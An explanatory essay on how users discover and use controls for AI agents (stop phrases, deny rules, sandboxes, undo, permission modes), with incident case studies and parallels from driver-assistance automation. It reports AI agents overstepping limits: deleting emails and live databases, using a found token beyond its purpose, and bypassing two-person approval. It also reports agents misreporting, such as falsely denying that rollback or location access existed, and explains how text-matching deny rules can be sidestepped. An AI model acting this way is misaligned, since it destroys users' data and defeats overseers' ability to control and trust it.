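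Users could manage their shared links by opening Settings, then Data Controls, then Shared Links, then Manage, according to Search Engine Land. But deleting a link does not remove copies that others have made. Growtika's *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed, Then Removed From Search, But Still Remain Online* (2025), a report by a marketing firm, counted more than 100,000 shared chats that the Internet Archive had saved before OpenAI acted. Most of those may never have appeared in Google, since the archive can store any public link.

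### Where each case broke

Each of the four cases involved two controls, and in most of them the two failed differently.

| Control | Did it exist? | Did the user know of it? | Could the user reach it in time? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw: stop phrase | Probably | Unknown | Yes, by phone | Not in the words Yue used |
| OpenClaw: ending the process | Yes | Yes | Only after many deletions | Yes |
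| Replit: freeze | Only as a typed instruction | Lemkin believed he had set one | Yes | No |
| Replit: rollback | Yes | Unknown, and the agent denied that it would work | Yes | Yes, though accounts differ on how |
| Meta AI: preview before posting | Yes | Users saw it, but some misread it | Yes | Not as a warning to those users |
| Meta AI: deleting posts | Yes | Unknown | Not before others had read them | Unknown for copies |
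| ChatGPT: search checkbox | Yes | Users saw it, but some misread it | Yes | It did what its small print described |
| ChatGPT: deleting a shared link | Yes | Unknown | Too late for many chats | Not for archived copies |

Other incidents in Wang's collection each had a single, clearer point of failure. A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records, with no approval step, after a request disguised as routine work. A coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for a stop button to help. ChatGPT addressed people by first names it had inferred from earlier chats, even when they had switched memory off. Those users had found the right control, but it did not do what they expected.

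Hardly any of the cases Wang and colleagues describe involve a person who never discovered a working control, and Replit's rollback comes closest. Such cases may go unreported, because the people in these reports, like survey respondents, cannot mention a control they have never heard of, and a journalist would need to know the product well to notice that they had missed one.

### Blaming the user

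Commentators often attributed these incidents to the user's beliefs or mistakes. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, on Replit, warned that people who build software with agents might overestimate or misunderstand them. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* noted that Yue had come to trust OpenClaw after weeks of good results on the test inbox.

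Yue probably did trust the agent too much. Her experience was real evidence of how it handled a small inbox, but the failure came from the size of the large one. Lee and See would call this trust that does not distinguish finely enough between tasks. Still, over-trust explains only why she started the job, not why three attempts to stop it failed. If the stop command had accepted ordinary words, she would have lost fewer emails, even with the same misplaced trust.

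Lemkin's case is weaker evidence of over-trust than it looks, because he warned the agent eleven times, which he would not have done if he had trusted it completely. He expected it to misbehave, and telling it not to was the only restraint he had.

Wang and colleagues found a wider pattern of missing controls. Users who regained control usually did so from outside the conversation with the agent. In one low-autonomy case, a voice assistant started playing loud music at 2 am while its owner was away. He could not stop it by phone, and it kept playing until the police entered his flat and unplugged it. In other cases, the maker could only fix the problem by withdrawing a feature from everyone.

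The companies' repairs are further evidence that design contributed to the harm. OpenClaw's developers added stop phrases, Replit separated its databases, and OpenAI removed its checkbox. Companies also change products to quiet bad publicity, so a repair does not prove that the old design caused the harm. But each change would help future users even if they are no more careful than the first ones.

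Some incidents do seem to result from over-trust. In 2016, a Tesla driver died when his car hit a lorry while its automated driving system was in control. His hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the last 37 minutes in which the system was engaged, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The steering wheel and brake pedal were in front of him, so making the controls easier to find would hardly have helped.

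Incident counts are a poor guide to how common over-trust is. Wang's team coded only what the reports showed and did not infer anyone's state of mind. Their closest category, unhealthy dependency, has just five high-autonomy incidents. A user who trusted an agent too much to keep checking its log would often appear in the data only as someone who failed to notice an error.

### Incidents that never become reports

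Which incidents enter the collections depends largely on news interest. Yue's lost emails attracted press interest because she works on AI safety at Meta, and Lemkin was posting about his project to an existing audience. The same losses would probably have gone unreported if they had happened to somebody without followers. Wang and colleagues warn that public records may favour severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, while companies rarely publish the failures they catch internally.

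Each collection also lacks many of the incidents in the other. Of the incidents with "agent" in the title, one collection listed 20 and the other 16, but only six appeared in both. If the collections were independent samples of the same pool, the pool would contain about 20 × 16 ÷ 6 ≈ 53 incidents, of which the two listed 30. Since both rely on news stories, they probably overlap more than independent samples would, so the true total could be higher than 53. Even that total would include only incidents that had become public.

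Wang's own search also missed some incidents. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 relevant incidents across the two collections. None of the 23 needed a new type of failure, so the omissions affect the counts more than the list of types.

Missing interface details are a bigger obstacle to studying how users find controls. Neither collection records how autonomously the agent was running, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result. An investigator would also need the product version, the permission mode, what was on the screen, and what the user tried and in what order. Yue's screenshot is unusually informative because it preserves her exact words and the times. From the OECD summary alone, a reader couldn't tell whether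 a stop command failed or the software never treated the sentence as a command.

Because the collections hold only failures, researchers cannot use them to tell which of two stop commands is more reliable. Suppose that people try to stop an agent 2,000 times and the stop command works in 95% of cases. It fails 100 times, and if one failure in ten reaches the news, the collections gain ten reports. A command that worked only half the time would produce the same ten reports from just 200 attempts. To tell the two apart, researchers would need the vendor's records of every attempt, including the successful ones.

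## Setting limits and finding settings by conversation

Yue and Lemkin both typed their limits into a chat, and neither limit held. Typing them was reasonable, because a chat box accepts any sentence and shows no list of functions, so it seems to be the place both to set limits and to ask which ones exist. But unlike a menu, which offers only the settings a program has, a chat lets users request a setting that doesn't exist and get a reply that sounds as though it does.

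Someone who has typed "do not delete anything" has little reason to look for a permissions page, because as far as they know, they have already set the limit.

### "Do not delete anything" as a typed instruction

Suppose the user in the folder example starts with that sentence. The software adds it to the model's context, which is all the text the model works from. The context also includes the request to tidy up, the file names and the results of earlier steps. The model then chooses one action at a time. The sentence influences each choice, but no program checks the chosen action against it.

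The model may misread the sentence. For example, tidying a folder often includes removing duplicates, so the model could read the instruction as protecting only originals. Anthropic warns that when two instructions in Claude's instruction files contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

Limits given only in the chat may also disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space, much as Yue's instruction did in OpenClaw. Users can avoid this by putting the limit in a file called CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder, because Claude Code rereads that file after condensing. But Anthropic describes such files as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee that Claude will comply. It recommends keeping each file under 200 lines because Claude follows longer ones less well.

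Asking Claude to remember the limit does not guarantee that the limit will be applied. Claude Code saves the request in the model's own notes and may display a message such as "Saved 2 memories". At the start of each conversation, it loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to these notes, whichever comes first, and the model opens the detailed notes when it needs them. A user could easily take the message as confirmation that the limit is in force.

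Even a model that nearly always follows the instruction can break it during a long task. If the folder contains 20 supposed duplicates and the model follows the instruction in 99% of its decisions, the chance that it deletes at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. This assumes the decisions are independent, which they may not be. For example, if the instruction drops out of the context halfway through, all the remaining duplicates are at risk.

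A limit typed into an approval prompt can also arrive too late. Claude Code lets users add a comment when they answer most approval prompts. According to Anthropic, if the user chooses "Yes" and adds "but leave the contract alone", Claude Code runs the action before passing the comment to the model. If the user chooses "No" with the same comment, Claude Code blocks the action, and the model receives the comment and continues working.

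### The same limit as a deny rule

In Claude Code, a "never" rule is called a deny rule. To block "rm", the usual command for deleting files, the user adds the rule Bash(rm *). Bash is the tool that runs shell commands, and the asterisk stands for any text.

When the model requests a command, Claude Code splits chained commands into parts and strips certain wrappers, such as a time limit. It then checks the parts against the deny, "ask" and "allow" rules, in that order. If a deny rule matches any part, the command does not run, whatever the model has concluded about the user's wishes. A narrower "allow" rule cannot make an exception. Anthropic says that a hook, a small program that users can set to run before each action, cannot make one either.

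However, the rule matches the text of a command, and there are many ways to write a command that deletes a file. Anthropic says that such a rule covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary". For a firmer limit, it recommends the sandbox, which the operating system enforces. According to a University of Vermont (2026) guide to Claude Code, the sandbox covers shell commands and every program they start, however the agent words the commands.

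| How the file is lost | Deny rule for "rm" | Sandbox that blocks writing to the folder |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs "rm", alone or in a chain of commands | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| The agent uses the delete option of "find", a search command | Does not match | Blocks it |
| The agent runs a Python script that deletes files | Does not match | Blocks it |
| The agent overwrites the file with its built-in editing tool | Does not match, though a rule for editing could | Does not apply |
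| The agent deletes an online copy through a connector | Does not match, though a rule for that connector could | Does not apply |

What happens to commands that the deny rule misses depends on the user's other rules and the permission mode. The Python script might trigger a prompt, but in Manual mode it would run without one for anyone who had allowed all Python commands, a kind of rule that many Claude Code users had created. The sandbox closes that gap, but it would also stop shell commands from moving files, and the user wanted files moved. For this task, a backup copy of the folder might be more useful than the deny rule or the sandbox.

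Users can also write a rule that protects nothing. Claude Code accepts a rule that forbids its Write tool from changing a particular folder, but it checks edits only against rules for the Edit tool, so the rule blocks nothing. A file named .claudeignore looks as if it should hide files from the agent, but it has no effect. In a user's personal settings, a rule against reading "/secrets" protects a folder of that name inside Claude Code's own settings folder and leaves the project's secrets folder readable. Someone who makes one of these mistakes has found the right control and may feel safer than someone who only typed the limit into the conversation.

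According to Anthropic, an add-on called a mod can approve an action that even a correct deny rule would block, unless the computer has settings managed by an organisation or the user has logged in through a Team or Enterprise account.

### From plain words to a rule

People who don't know command names need a way to turn "never delete anything" into a limit that software enforces. Yan put the language model that labelled tools from their descriptions into a program between the agent and its tools. When the agent tries to use a tool, the program looks up the tool's label, such as "deleting" or "spending", and applies the user's plain-language rule for it. If several rules match, the strictest applies, and if the model is unsure of the label, the program asks the user.

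The labelling model matched human annotators' full set of action labels on 69% of 100 unseen tools, and their main action on 90%. Yan had deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model might do better on ordinary ones. But the program goes by what a tool can do in general and doesn't check each use, so if one tool both moved and deleted files, a "never delete" rule would probably block the moves too.

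A chat tool could use the same approach when someone types a limit. It could offer to create a rule and show which actions the rule would and wouldn't stop, instead of replying "Understood". It would first have to ask what the user meant, since some users want no file to ever disappear and others only want to approve each deletion.

### Learning what to say to a machine

Designers of speech systems ran into the problem of invisible functions decades ago. Nicole Yankelovich's *How do users know what to say?* (1996) compares a speech-only interface to a command line, because neither shows users what the system can and cannot do. Yankelovich, Levow and Marx (1995), in *Designing SpeechActs*, concluded from tests of an experimental speech system that designers should build speech interfaces from scratch instead of translating them from graphical ones. Corbett and Weber (2016) also faced the problem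 of invisible functions, in a hands-free phone interface for people with limited hand dexterity.

Yankelovich also noticed that once people start speaking to a system, they assume it has abilities it lacks. *Conversational User Interfaces for Blind Knowledge Workers* (Dent and Ramea, 2020) summarises her remedy, which was to word the system's prompts so carefully that users had little room to say something it could not handle. This is hard to apply to an AI agent, whose main attraction is that people can ask for almost anything.

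Regular use does not seem to fill the gap. Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really bad PA*, interviewed 14 people who had regularly used a voice assistant for at least a month, ten of whom used Siri. Their expectations differed greatly from what the systems could do. They most often used the assistants to check the weather and set reminders, and only one person preferred the assistant to other ways of doing things. They typically began with an ordinary sentence, then cut it down to keywords until it worked.

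Users at least learned from those failures where the limits were. When an agent accepts "do not delete anything" in any wording, users discover its limits only after a file goes missing.

Conversation helped some people reach functions they already knew about. One of Luger and Sellen's interviewees used Siri for reminders and alarms because setting one by hand took four to seven steps. An assistant that opened the right settings page on request would also make settings easier to find, even for users who don't know the menu.

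In the 2023 study *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers*, nine of 15 users of Amazon's Alexa said they struggled to discover its functions. They felt they used only the most basic ones, although they knew that many other useful "skills" existed. Five did not know that Alexa's applications were called skills, so they lacked the word they needed to search for them. The researchers call this a discoverability problem, though it is partly one of findability.

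Freedom to say anything can also make people hesitate. In *Exploring Interactions with Voice-Controlled TV* (2019), eight participants appreciated on-screen examples of commands, and seven wanted more instructions in a help page or manual. One worried about asking for things the system would not do. Another began a command and gave up, saying "I don't know". Such hesitation could be harmful with a safety control, because the agent keeps working while the user figures out how to phrase a stop command.

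### Hints during a conversation

*What Can I Say?* (Kirschthaler, Porcheron and Fischer, 2020) tested two ways of telling people what they could say next. Participants ordered takeaway food by voice three times, using a system that a person operated behind the scenes. In one round the system listed the options at every stage, in another participants had to ask for them, and in a third they got no help.

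Both kinds of help led to significantly fewer errors and more completed stages than no help, according to Horizon CDT's *Supporting discoverability in voice interfaces* (2020), an account of the experiment by one of its researchers. The automatic list also made the task significantly faster than no help, despite its longer prompts. The only significant difference between the two kinds of help was that the automatic list took fewer turns. Even so, most participants said they would rather ask for help if they used the system often. Participants did worst in their first round, whichever version they had, and then improved, so people may need fewer hints after a little practice.

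These results are encouraging for someone stuck partway through an order. They are weaker evidence on whether people would find an undo or a log, because participants needed the options to complete their order, just as they needed the swipe in Mackamul's sixth task.

The timing of a suggestion also matters. Suggestions that appear only once someone starts typing do little for people who don't know what to ask. *Snowy* (2021), a system for exploring data in ordinary language, addresses this by offering suggestions at the start of a session, after an earlier request, or when the user selects points on a chart. An agent could likewise mention its restore command when the user selects a file the agent has changed.

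A spoken or written hint also has to be short. *Follow-on Question Suggestion via Voice Hints for Voice Assistants* (2023) proposes using one sentence to name topics the user could ask about, instead of reading out a list of questions. In the folder task, the assistant might say, "You can also ask me what I deleted and how to get it back," which is useful only if it then answers correctly.

### What an assistant can know about its own settings

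A model has no direct view of the product it runs in. It answers questions from its training, the text in its context and any files or documentation it can open, so its reliability depends on which of these sources, if any, contains the answer.

| The user's question | Where the answer lies | How the reply can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What have I told you not to do? | The conversation and instruction files | The software may have condensed the instruction away |
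| Which actions do my rules block? | The settings files | The model may answer without opening them |
| Can I reverse this? | The documentation and the state of the backups | Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible |
| Do you know where I am? | The data that the app passes to the model | The data may reach the model only for some requests |

Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, illustrates the last row. It denied having access to the user's location and then named a nearby restaurant. If the app supplied the location only when a request needed it, the denial could have been true of the model's context at that moment. But it would still have misled anyone who wanted to know what the product could do, and anyone who believed it would have had no reason to look for the location setting.

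A limit can be enforced without appearing in the model's context. Anthropic says that Claude Code removes a tool from that context when a deny rule covers the whole tool. If a user then asks why the model can't run commands, the reply might be that it has no such ability, with no mention that the user could restore it by removing a rule. When a rule covers only some uses of a tool, the tool stays in the context, and Claude Code blocks those uses when the model attempts them. In both cases the "/permissions" command is a better source than the model, because it lists every rule and the file each one comes from.

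Asking the model makes more sense when the question is about text it has received. Some older versions of Claude Code did not list every instruction file they had loaded, and Anthropic tells users of those versions to ask Claude what its project instructions say. A correct answer shows that the file reached the model, but not that the model will follow the instructions in it.

Before language models, designers could write an assistant's answers by hand. Dent and Ramea built a voice assistant for office printers that offer nearly a hundred selections, including staplers that many users don't know exist. Users could ask it to describe any function and its options. The assistant covered only about half of the selections, but its designers could check what it told people about each one it covered.

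The maker of a modern assistant can use the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's messages, to tell the model to consult the product's documentation before answering a question about settings, and to admit when it cannot check. The model may not follow this guidance every time, because it is also a typed instruction. The documentation may be out of date too, like the FAQ that described Anthropic's connectors as mostly read-only.

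### Whether assistants should volunteer controls

An assistant that mentions a control unprompted can reach people who would not have thought to ask about it. It can also mention the control at the right moment, which Mackamul's opening animations could not do. For example, an agent about to delete 20 files could say where it will keep copies and how to restore them.

The most familiar objection to suggestions in conversation is that they interrupt people. *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers* reports that users strongly disliked Alexa's suggestions after a command, because they slowed people down and were often unrelated to the task. Irrelevance seems easier to fix than delay, since an agent's software can detect when a deletion is about to happen and could offer a relevant suggestion then.

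A wrong hint could cost users more than a correct one saves. Suppose each deletion task has a 5% chance of a $500 mistake, which a restore panel would reverse. If 30% of users would restore the file without a hint and 80% with one, a correct hint reduces the expected loss from $17.50 to $5. That saves $12.50, while ten seconds of reading costs about four cents at Herley's $14.50 an hour. Now suppose the hint is wrong and the tool has no restore panel. If users feel protected and check less carefully, raising the chance of a mistake to 15%, the expected loss rises from $25 to $75. With these invented figures, hints do more harm than good once more than one in five is wrong.

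The example also shows why reassurance is a problem even when the hint is accurate. If users checked so little because the restore panel worked that the chance of a mistake rose above 17.5%, they would lose more than they did without the hint.

A company's interests may influence which controls its tool mentions. Anthropic's approval prompts in Claude Code already offer one control when it is relevant, the switch to auto mode, but that control is for users who want fewer interruptions. The same prompts could also mention the sandbox or a way to restore files.

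Fixed text would avoid some wrong answers. The software could detect that the agent is about to delete something, check whether a backup exists, and display a sentence the designers wrote in advance. The model could still answer follow-up questions, preferably with a link to the setting so the user can check the answer.

A tester could measure how often a model gives wrong answers about its settings by preparing 50 accounts with known settings, asking the same questions in everyday language on each, and comparing the replies with the real settings. The tester should count replies that claim a protection the tool lacks separately from replies that overlook one it has, because the first kind encourages risk and the second leads people to give up on a control that works. Even if all 50 replies were correct, the 95% Wilson interval for the true error rate would extend up to about 7%.

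Measuring the effect on users would take a second experiment, in which a random half of them saw the restore hint before the agent's first deletion. The researcher would count how many files each group recovered and how many harmful deletions each group approved.

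## Which findings from other software carry over to AI tools

Most research on how people find controls comes from software that waits for its user. Someone using a charting app starts nearly every action and usually sees the result at once, whereas an agent keeps working while its user reads something else. Findings about how people see, read and get used to things should still apply fairly well to agents, but those that depend on the software waiting are more doubtful.

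| Finding or assumption | Judgement for AI tools | Evidence from AI tools themselves |
|---|---|---|
| People find visible, well-labelled controls near the task more often | Likely to hold | Experiments on wording, but not on discovery |
| People pay less attention to repeated prompts | Likely to hold | Usage records and surveys, but no long experiment |
| Trying things out is safe because actions can be undone | Holds in part | Incidents and product documentation |
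| A setting has the same effect each time | Holds in part | Product inspections and incidents |
| The interface stays stable long enough to learn | Fails for some agents | Documented changes, but no measure of their effect on users |
| Use teaches users what they lack | Holds in part | Usage records with several possible explanations |
| Slow discovery costs only time | Fails when harm is fast | Incidents |

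### Visible controls and repeated prompts

Participants in Sadana's experiment found features with a visual cue about twice as often as features without one. People use the same visual perception when they look at an agent's window, so more of them should find an undo button beside the list of changed files than an undo command in a settings menu. This is an argument by analogy, however. Hossain's experiment with approval screens showed that the information on a screen affects decisions, but every participant saw a screen, so the experiment did not test whether people find controls.

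A control placed near the task, such as a button beside the file list, does little for a user who is in a meeting while the task runs. Designers can instead choose when a control appears. Salerno and colleagues report that Zhou's team found that 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during the task, not just at the end. This preference does not show that the participants caught more mistakes that way.

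Habituation probably carries over too. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had to check a machine's recommendations came to accept them with little scrutiny. The data on agents fit this pattern, since users approve more than nine in ten prompts and a third of Salerno's respondents said they had become less careful. But people who learn that nearly all requests are harmless would also approve more of them. A researcher could distinguish habituation from this learning by showing the same harmful request to some users as their 10th prompt and to others as their 500th, with equally clear signs of danger.

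### Undo, settings and layouts that change

People can explore ordinary software freely if they trust that they can undo their mistakes. Mackamul's participants found a hidden swipe by trying taps and long presses, which were harmless. Opening an agent's menus is just as safe. Testing a permission setting is riskier, because users can only see what auto-approve does by letting the agent act, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

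An undo may also work for one way of performing an action but not another. Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, used to keep a deleted storage volume for 48 hours if the customer deleted it on the dashboard. Deletions through its API, the interface that other programs use, were immediate and permanent. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April asked whether any copy survived. An employee replied that the 48-hour period applied only to dashboard deletions. A cautious customer who had tested the undo on the dashboard would have been wrong to expect it to cover deletions by an agent that used the API.

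As in other software, users can assume that an enforced limit has the same effect each time. For example, Claude Code's deny rules block a matching command regardless of the model's reasoning. The assumption is weaker where a model interprets the setting, as when Claude created an email draft under "Needs approval". One successful test of such a setting is weaker evidence that it will work again than the same test would be in a word processor.

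A control that works for people can also fail to restrict an AI agent. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. An engineer might reasonably have expected the rule to apply to anything working on their behalf.

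Users also need time to learn an interface before it changes. Within about five months of its release, auto-review replaced asking the user as Claude Code's default. Railway also changed its rule on deletions, and those made through the API have been reversible for 48 hours since 1 May 2026, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Customers who still believe the old rule will only be too careful, but a change in the other direction would leave them expecting to undo deletions that were permanent. Ordinary apps move their settings too, so AI tools differ only in degree, and how much that difference slows learning is unknown.

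### What use teaches

Carroll and Rosson already doubted that people learn a program's functions by using it, and people may learn even less when they delegate the work. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Balepur's team in which students using coding agents were at first better at completing their tasks but understood the code less well. Understanding code is different from knowing an agent's controls, but people who skip the steps of a task have fewer chances to notice what they lack.

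In Anthropic's usage records, experienced users interrupted Claude Code more often than new users and relied on auto-approve more, which suggests that people do learn some controls. People have a reason to use both in ordinary work, because they see agents go wrong and get tired of prompts. They have no comparable reason to look for a backup setting, so their learning to interrupt an agent is poor evidence that they will learn to protect their files.

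### A deletion in nine seconds

Someone who takes a month to discover a faster way to sort a spreadsheet loses some convenience, but when someone is using an AI agent, even a few seconds' delay in finding a control can matter.

In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent hit a credentials problem in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found a token, a stored key to the company's Railway account, in an unrelated file, then deleted the volume with a single request, which Crane said took nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* relies on his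 post, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

Suppose a similar deletion took 9 seconds and could be stopped at any point. If a user watching the screen took 4 seconds to notice the danger and another 8 to find the stop control (both figures are illustrative), they would be 3 seconds too late. If a permanent stop button cut the search to 2 seconds, they would have 3 seconds to spare, so findability can still matter at this speed.

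Few people watch an agent constantly, though. Suppose someone glances at the screen once a minute and recognises the danger immediately. With an 8-second search, they would have to glance during the first of the nine seconds, a chance of 1 in 60. With the 2-second button, the chance would be 7 in 60, or about 12%.

There was probably no such chance in the real case. The nine seconds in Crane's account were the time the request itself took, and stopping the agent after it had sent the request would probably not have cancelled the deletion. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, that the company's API ran such deletions immediately and gave no way to undo them.

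At that speed, only a protection already in place could have helped, and a typed instruction was not enough. The agent had rules against destructive actions that nobody had requested, and when Crane asked for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. A confirmation step that the agent could not complete by itself might have worked, as might the 48-hour delay that Railway's dashboard already had. With that delay, it would hardly matter whether the user took 12 seconds or 12 minutes to find the undo.

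Railway eventually recovered the database, but the delay in finding a way to restore it still caused harm. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane did not know whether Railway could recover the data, and he had gone back to a three-month-old backup. Customers whose bookings were missing arrived at car rental firms, and Crane spent a day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab says the deletion had also made the backups look unavailable on Railway's screens.

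### Are permissive settings easier to discover?

Every approval prompt interrupts users, which gives them a reason to look for the setting that turns the prompts off. Claude Code offers a switch to auto mode as one of the answers to the prompt. Auto-approve doesn't interrupt users, so they have no similar reason to look for a stricter setting until harm occurs. Users will therefore probably discover permissive controls sooner than restrictive ones, though this is an inference from how the tools work and nobody has tested it directly.

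Users could get far more reminders to loosen a permission setting than to tighten it. If an agent takes 20 actions a day and prompts the user before each one, the user gets 20 daily reminders that a looser setting would be convenient. If one action in 1,000 does harm and the user notices one harmful action in five, a user who has turned prompts off notices harm once in 5,000 actions, or about once in 250 working days.

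Access tokens have a similar asymmetry, because users get an error and look for a broader token when theirs is too narrow for the work, but get no error when it is too broad. Crane created the PocketOS token only to manage web domains, and says Railway never warned him that it could delete data. He believed Railway had no narrower tokens. According to Abdelwahab, it did, but the process did not make clear which to choose, and the easiest choice was the broadest token.

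Crane therefore seems to have missed a permission control. It might not have helped, because Railway's narrower tokens limit which projects a program can reach, and one that covered the live project might still have allowed the deletion.

Some proposed permission systems could strengthen the asymmetry. Michael and Roesner found two that turn a user's answers to prompts into lasting policy, with no way to prevent or reverse this. If a tired user answers "allow" in such a system, they might not see later prompts that could have made them reconsider.

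Users may also move to stricter settings without suffering a loss themselves. An employer may impose a stricter setting, or a notice may mention one. News of someone else's loss can also prompt the change, and Crane's post urged other Railway customers to check their tokens. The asymmetry therefore concerns what users learn from everyday use, and it would matter less in a company that trains its staff.

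Nearly all the Word users who wrote to Jared Spool had kept the default settings, whereas most Claude Code users had loosened its permission prompts. Claude Code's prompts repeatedly interrupted users and Word's defaults didn't, which could explain the different results. Another possible explanation is that many Claude Code users are programmers.

The rise in auto-approve among experienced users is also consistent with the asymmetry, but growing trust could explain it as well. If few people went back to manual approval now that auto-review is the default, that wouldn't prove much either, because they might be leaving the default alone or might know about manual approval and not want it.

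A better test would randomly assign new users to start on manual approval or auto-review, make the switch equally visible in both modes, and exclude users who suffered a loss. After three months, the researchers would count how many users had switched and ask everyone, in general terms, what other settings the tool offered.

| Explanation | Leave manual approval | Leave auto-review | Who knows of the other setting |
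|---|---|---|---|
| People leave defaults alone | Few | Few | No clear prediction |
| People prefer fewer prompts | Many | Few | Both groups equally |
| Everyday use reveals mainly permissive settings | Many | Few | Mostly those who started on manual approval |

The inference would be wrong if people who started on auto-review learned of manual approval as early and as often as the other group learned of auto-review. If they learned of it later or less often, the researchers could tell a random half of them that manual approval exists. If hardly any of those people then switched, the difference in awareness would be real but would explain little of the under-use of manual approval.

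### Mode confusion in aircraft and cars

Aircraft automation and driver assistance are more like AI agents than a charting app is, because the machine keeps acting while a person supervises it. Wang and colleagues cite work by Nadine Sarter and David Woods on mode confusion. For example, a pilot might enter a number as an angle of descent while the autopilot is set to treat it as a rate of descent. The pilot knows where the control is but enters a value meant for a different mode.

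Tesla's Autopilot has produced a similar problem. It combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control, which manages the speed. If the driver turns the wheel far enough, Autosteer switches off but cruise control stays on. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, examined 446 crashes in detail for *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In 55 of them, the driver appeared to have switched off Autosteer by accident or without knowing it, and 43 of those 55 cars crashed less than five seconds later.

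The override worked in these cars, but it stopped only half of the automation. Other makers' systems that NHTSA tested suspended lane assistance while the driver steered and then resumed it. An agent's stop button could similarly mislead users if it ended the model's reply but left a command running in the background. A stop control should therefore show what is still running.

Drivers may also misjudge what the system can do. NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" might invite too much trust, since other carmakers generally used words such as "assist". When it closed its investigation, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It based this on crashes and the car's design, which are weaker evidence of what drivers believe than asking them would be.

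### A brake pedal needs no searching

For 109 crashes in which a Tesla hit something in its path, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been visible. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, but for at least ten seconds in only 19. A person who needed 12 seconds, as in the earlier example, would have been too late in at least 90 of the crashes.

In 82% of 135 incidents with usable data, drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, even though they did not have to look for the brake pedal. As in the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, the problem was inattention rather than difficulty finding the control. The figures come only from crashes, so they do not show how often drivers braked in time.

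Some cars try to measure the driver's attention. In 2024, Ford cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a summary by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. The Philadelphia driver was also speeding and impaired by alcohol.

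In the San Antonio crash, the car's records show that the driver looked ahead for at most 0.4 of the last five seconds before impact (NTSB, 2026), but the monitoring system rated him attentive. It had alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the impact, but a brief glance was enough to reset its timer. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention. Like that glance, a click on "allow" in an AI tool shows that the user responded, but not that they read anything.

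### What regulators say about prominent controls

In a 2023 recall notice, Tesla accepted that the "prominence and scope" of Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The company sent out a software update with stronger warnings, which had reached 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). So a company that can update its product remotely can deliver a control to nearly all its users.

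Providing a control does not mean that people use it. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a review of whether the update was adequate, listing 20 crashes. According to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), Tesla had said that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. Low adoption of an optional restriction would fit the asymmetry, but the document does not give the number of owners who opted in, which would be needed to check this.

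NTSB also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking and for allowing cruise speeds up to 20 mph above the limit. It recommended taking the first choice away from drivers by keeping the braking system on whenever the hands-free mode is in use. The San Antonio driver had left the system on and it did not brake, and NTSB thought that both crashes were probably beyond what it could handle. The case for making the system compulsory therefore rests on other crashes that it could prevent.

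Better automation can also reduce the need for an override. Tesla's "actually smart summon" feature moves a car at low speed while its owner supervises from a phone, much as Summer Yue tried to supervise OpenClaw. The US regulator found that cars had hit gates and parked vehicles, often early in a session when the owner's view was limited. Tesla's updates mainly improved how the car detects obstacles. According to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*, the regulator closed the case in April 2026, citing these fixes and the low frequency and severity of the incidents.

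### Trained operators and open-ended agents

Pilots train on their aircraft's modes, which a manual can list in full, but nobody can list everything an agent might do with an access token it finds. If trained pilots lose track of a fixed set of modes, untrained users will probably have at least as much trouble with an open-ended agent. Drivers fall somewhere in between, since they have a licence but may never have been taught to use the car's automation.

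Other differences make agents easier to supervise. A car at 70 mph cannot pause while its driver finds a control, but an agent can usually pause before deleting something, and a hosting company can keep the deleted data for two days. Many of an agent's actions also do no harm if they go wrong, so a maker can require a pause only for the few that could cause harm. The evidence from vehicles is therefore more useful for predicting where people's attention will fail than for judging which protections are possible for agents.
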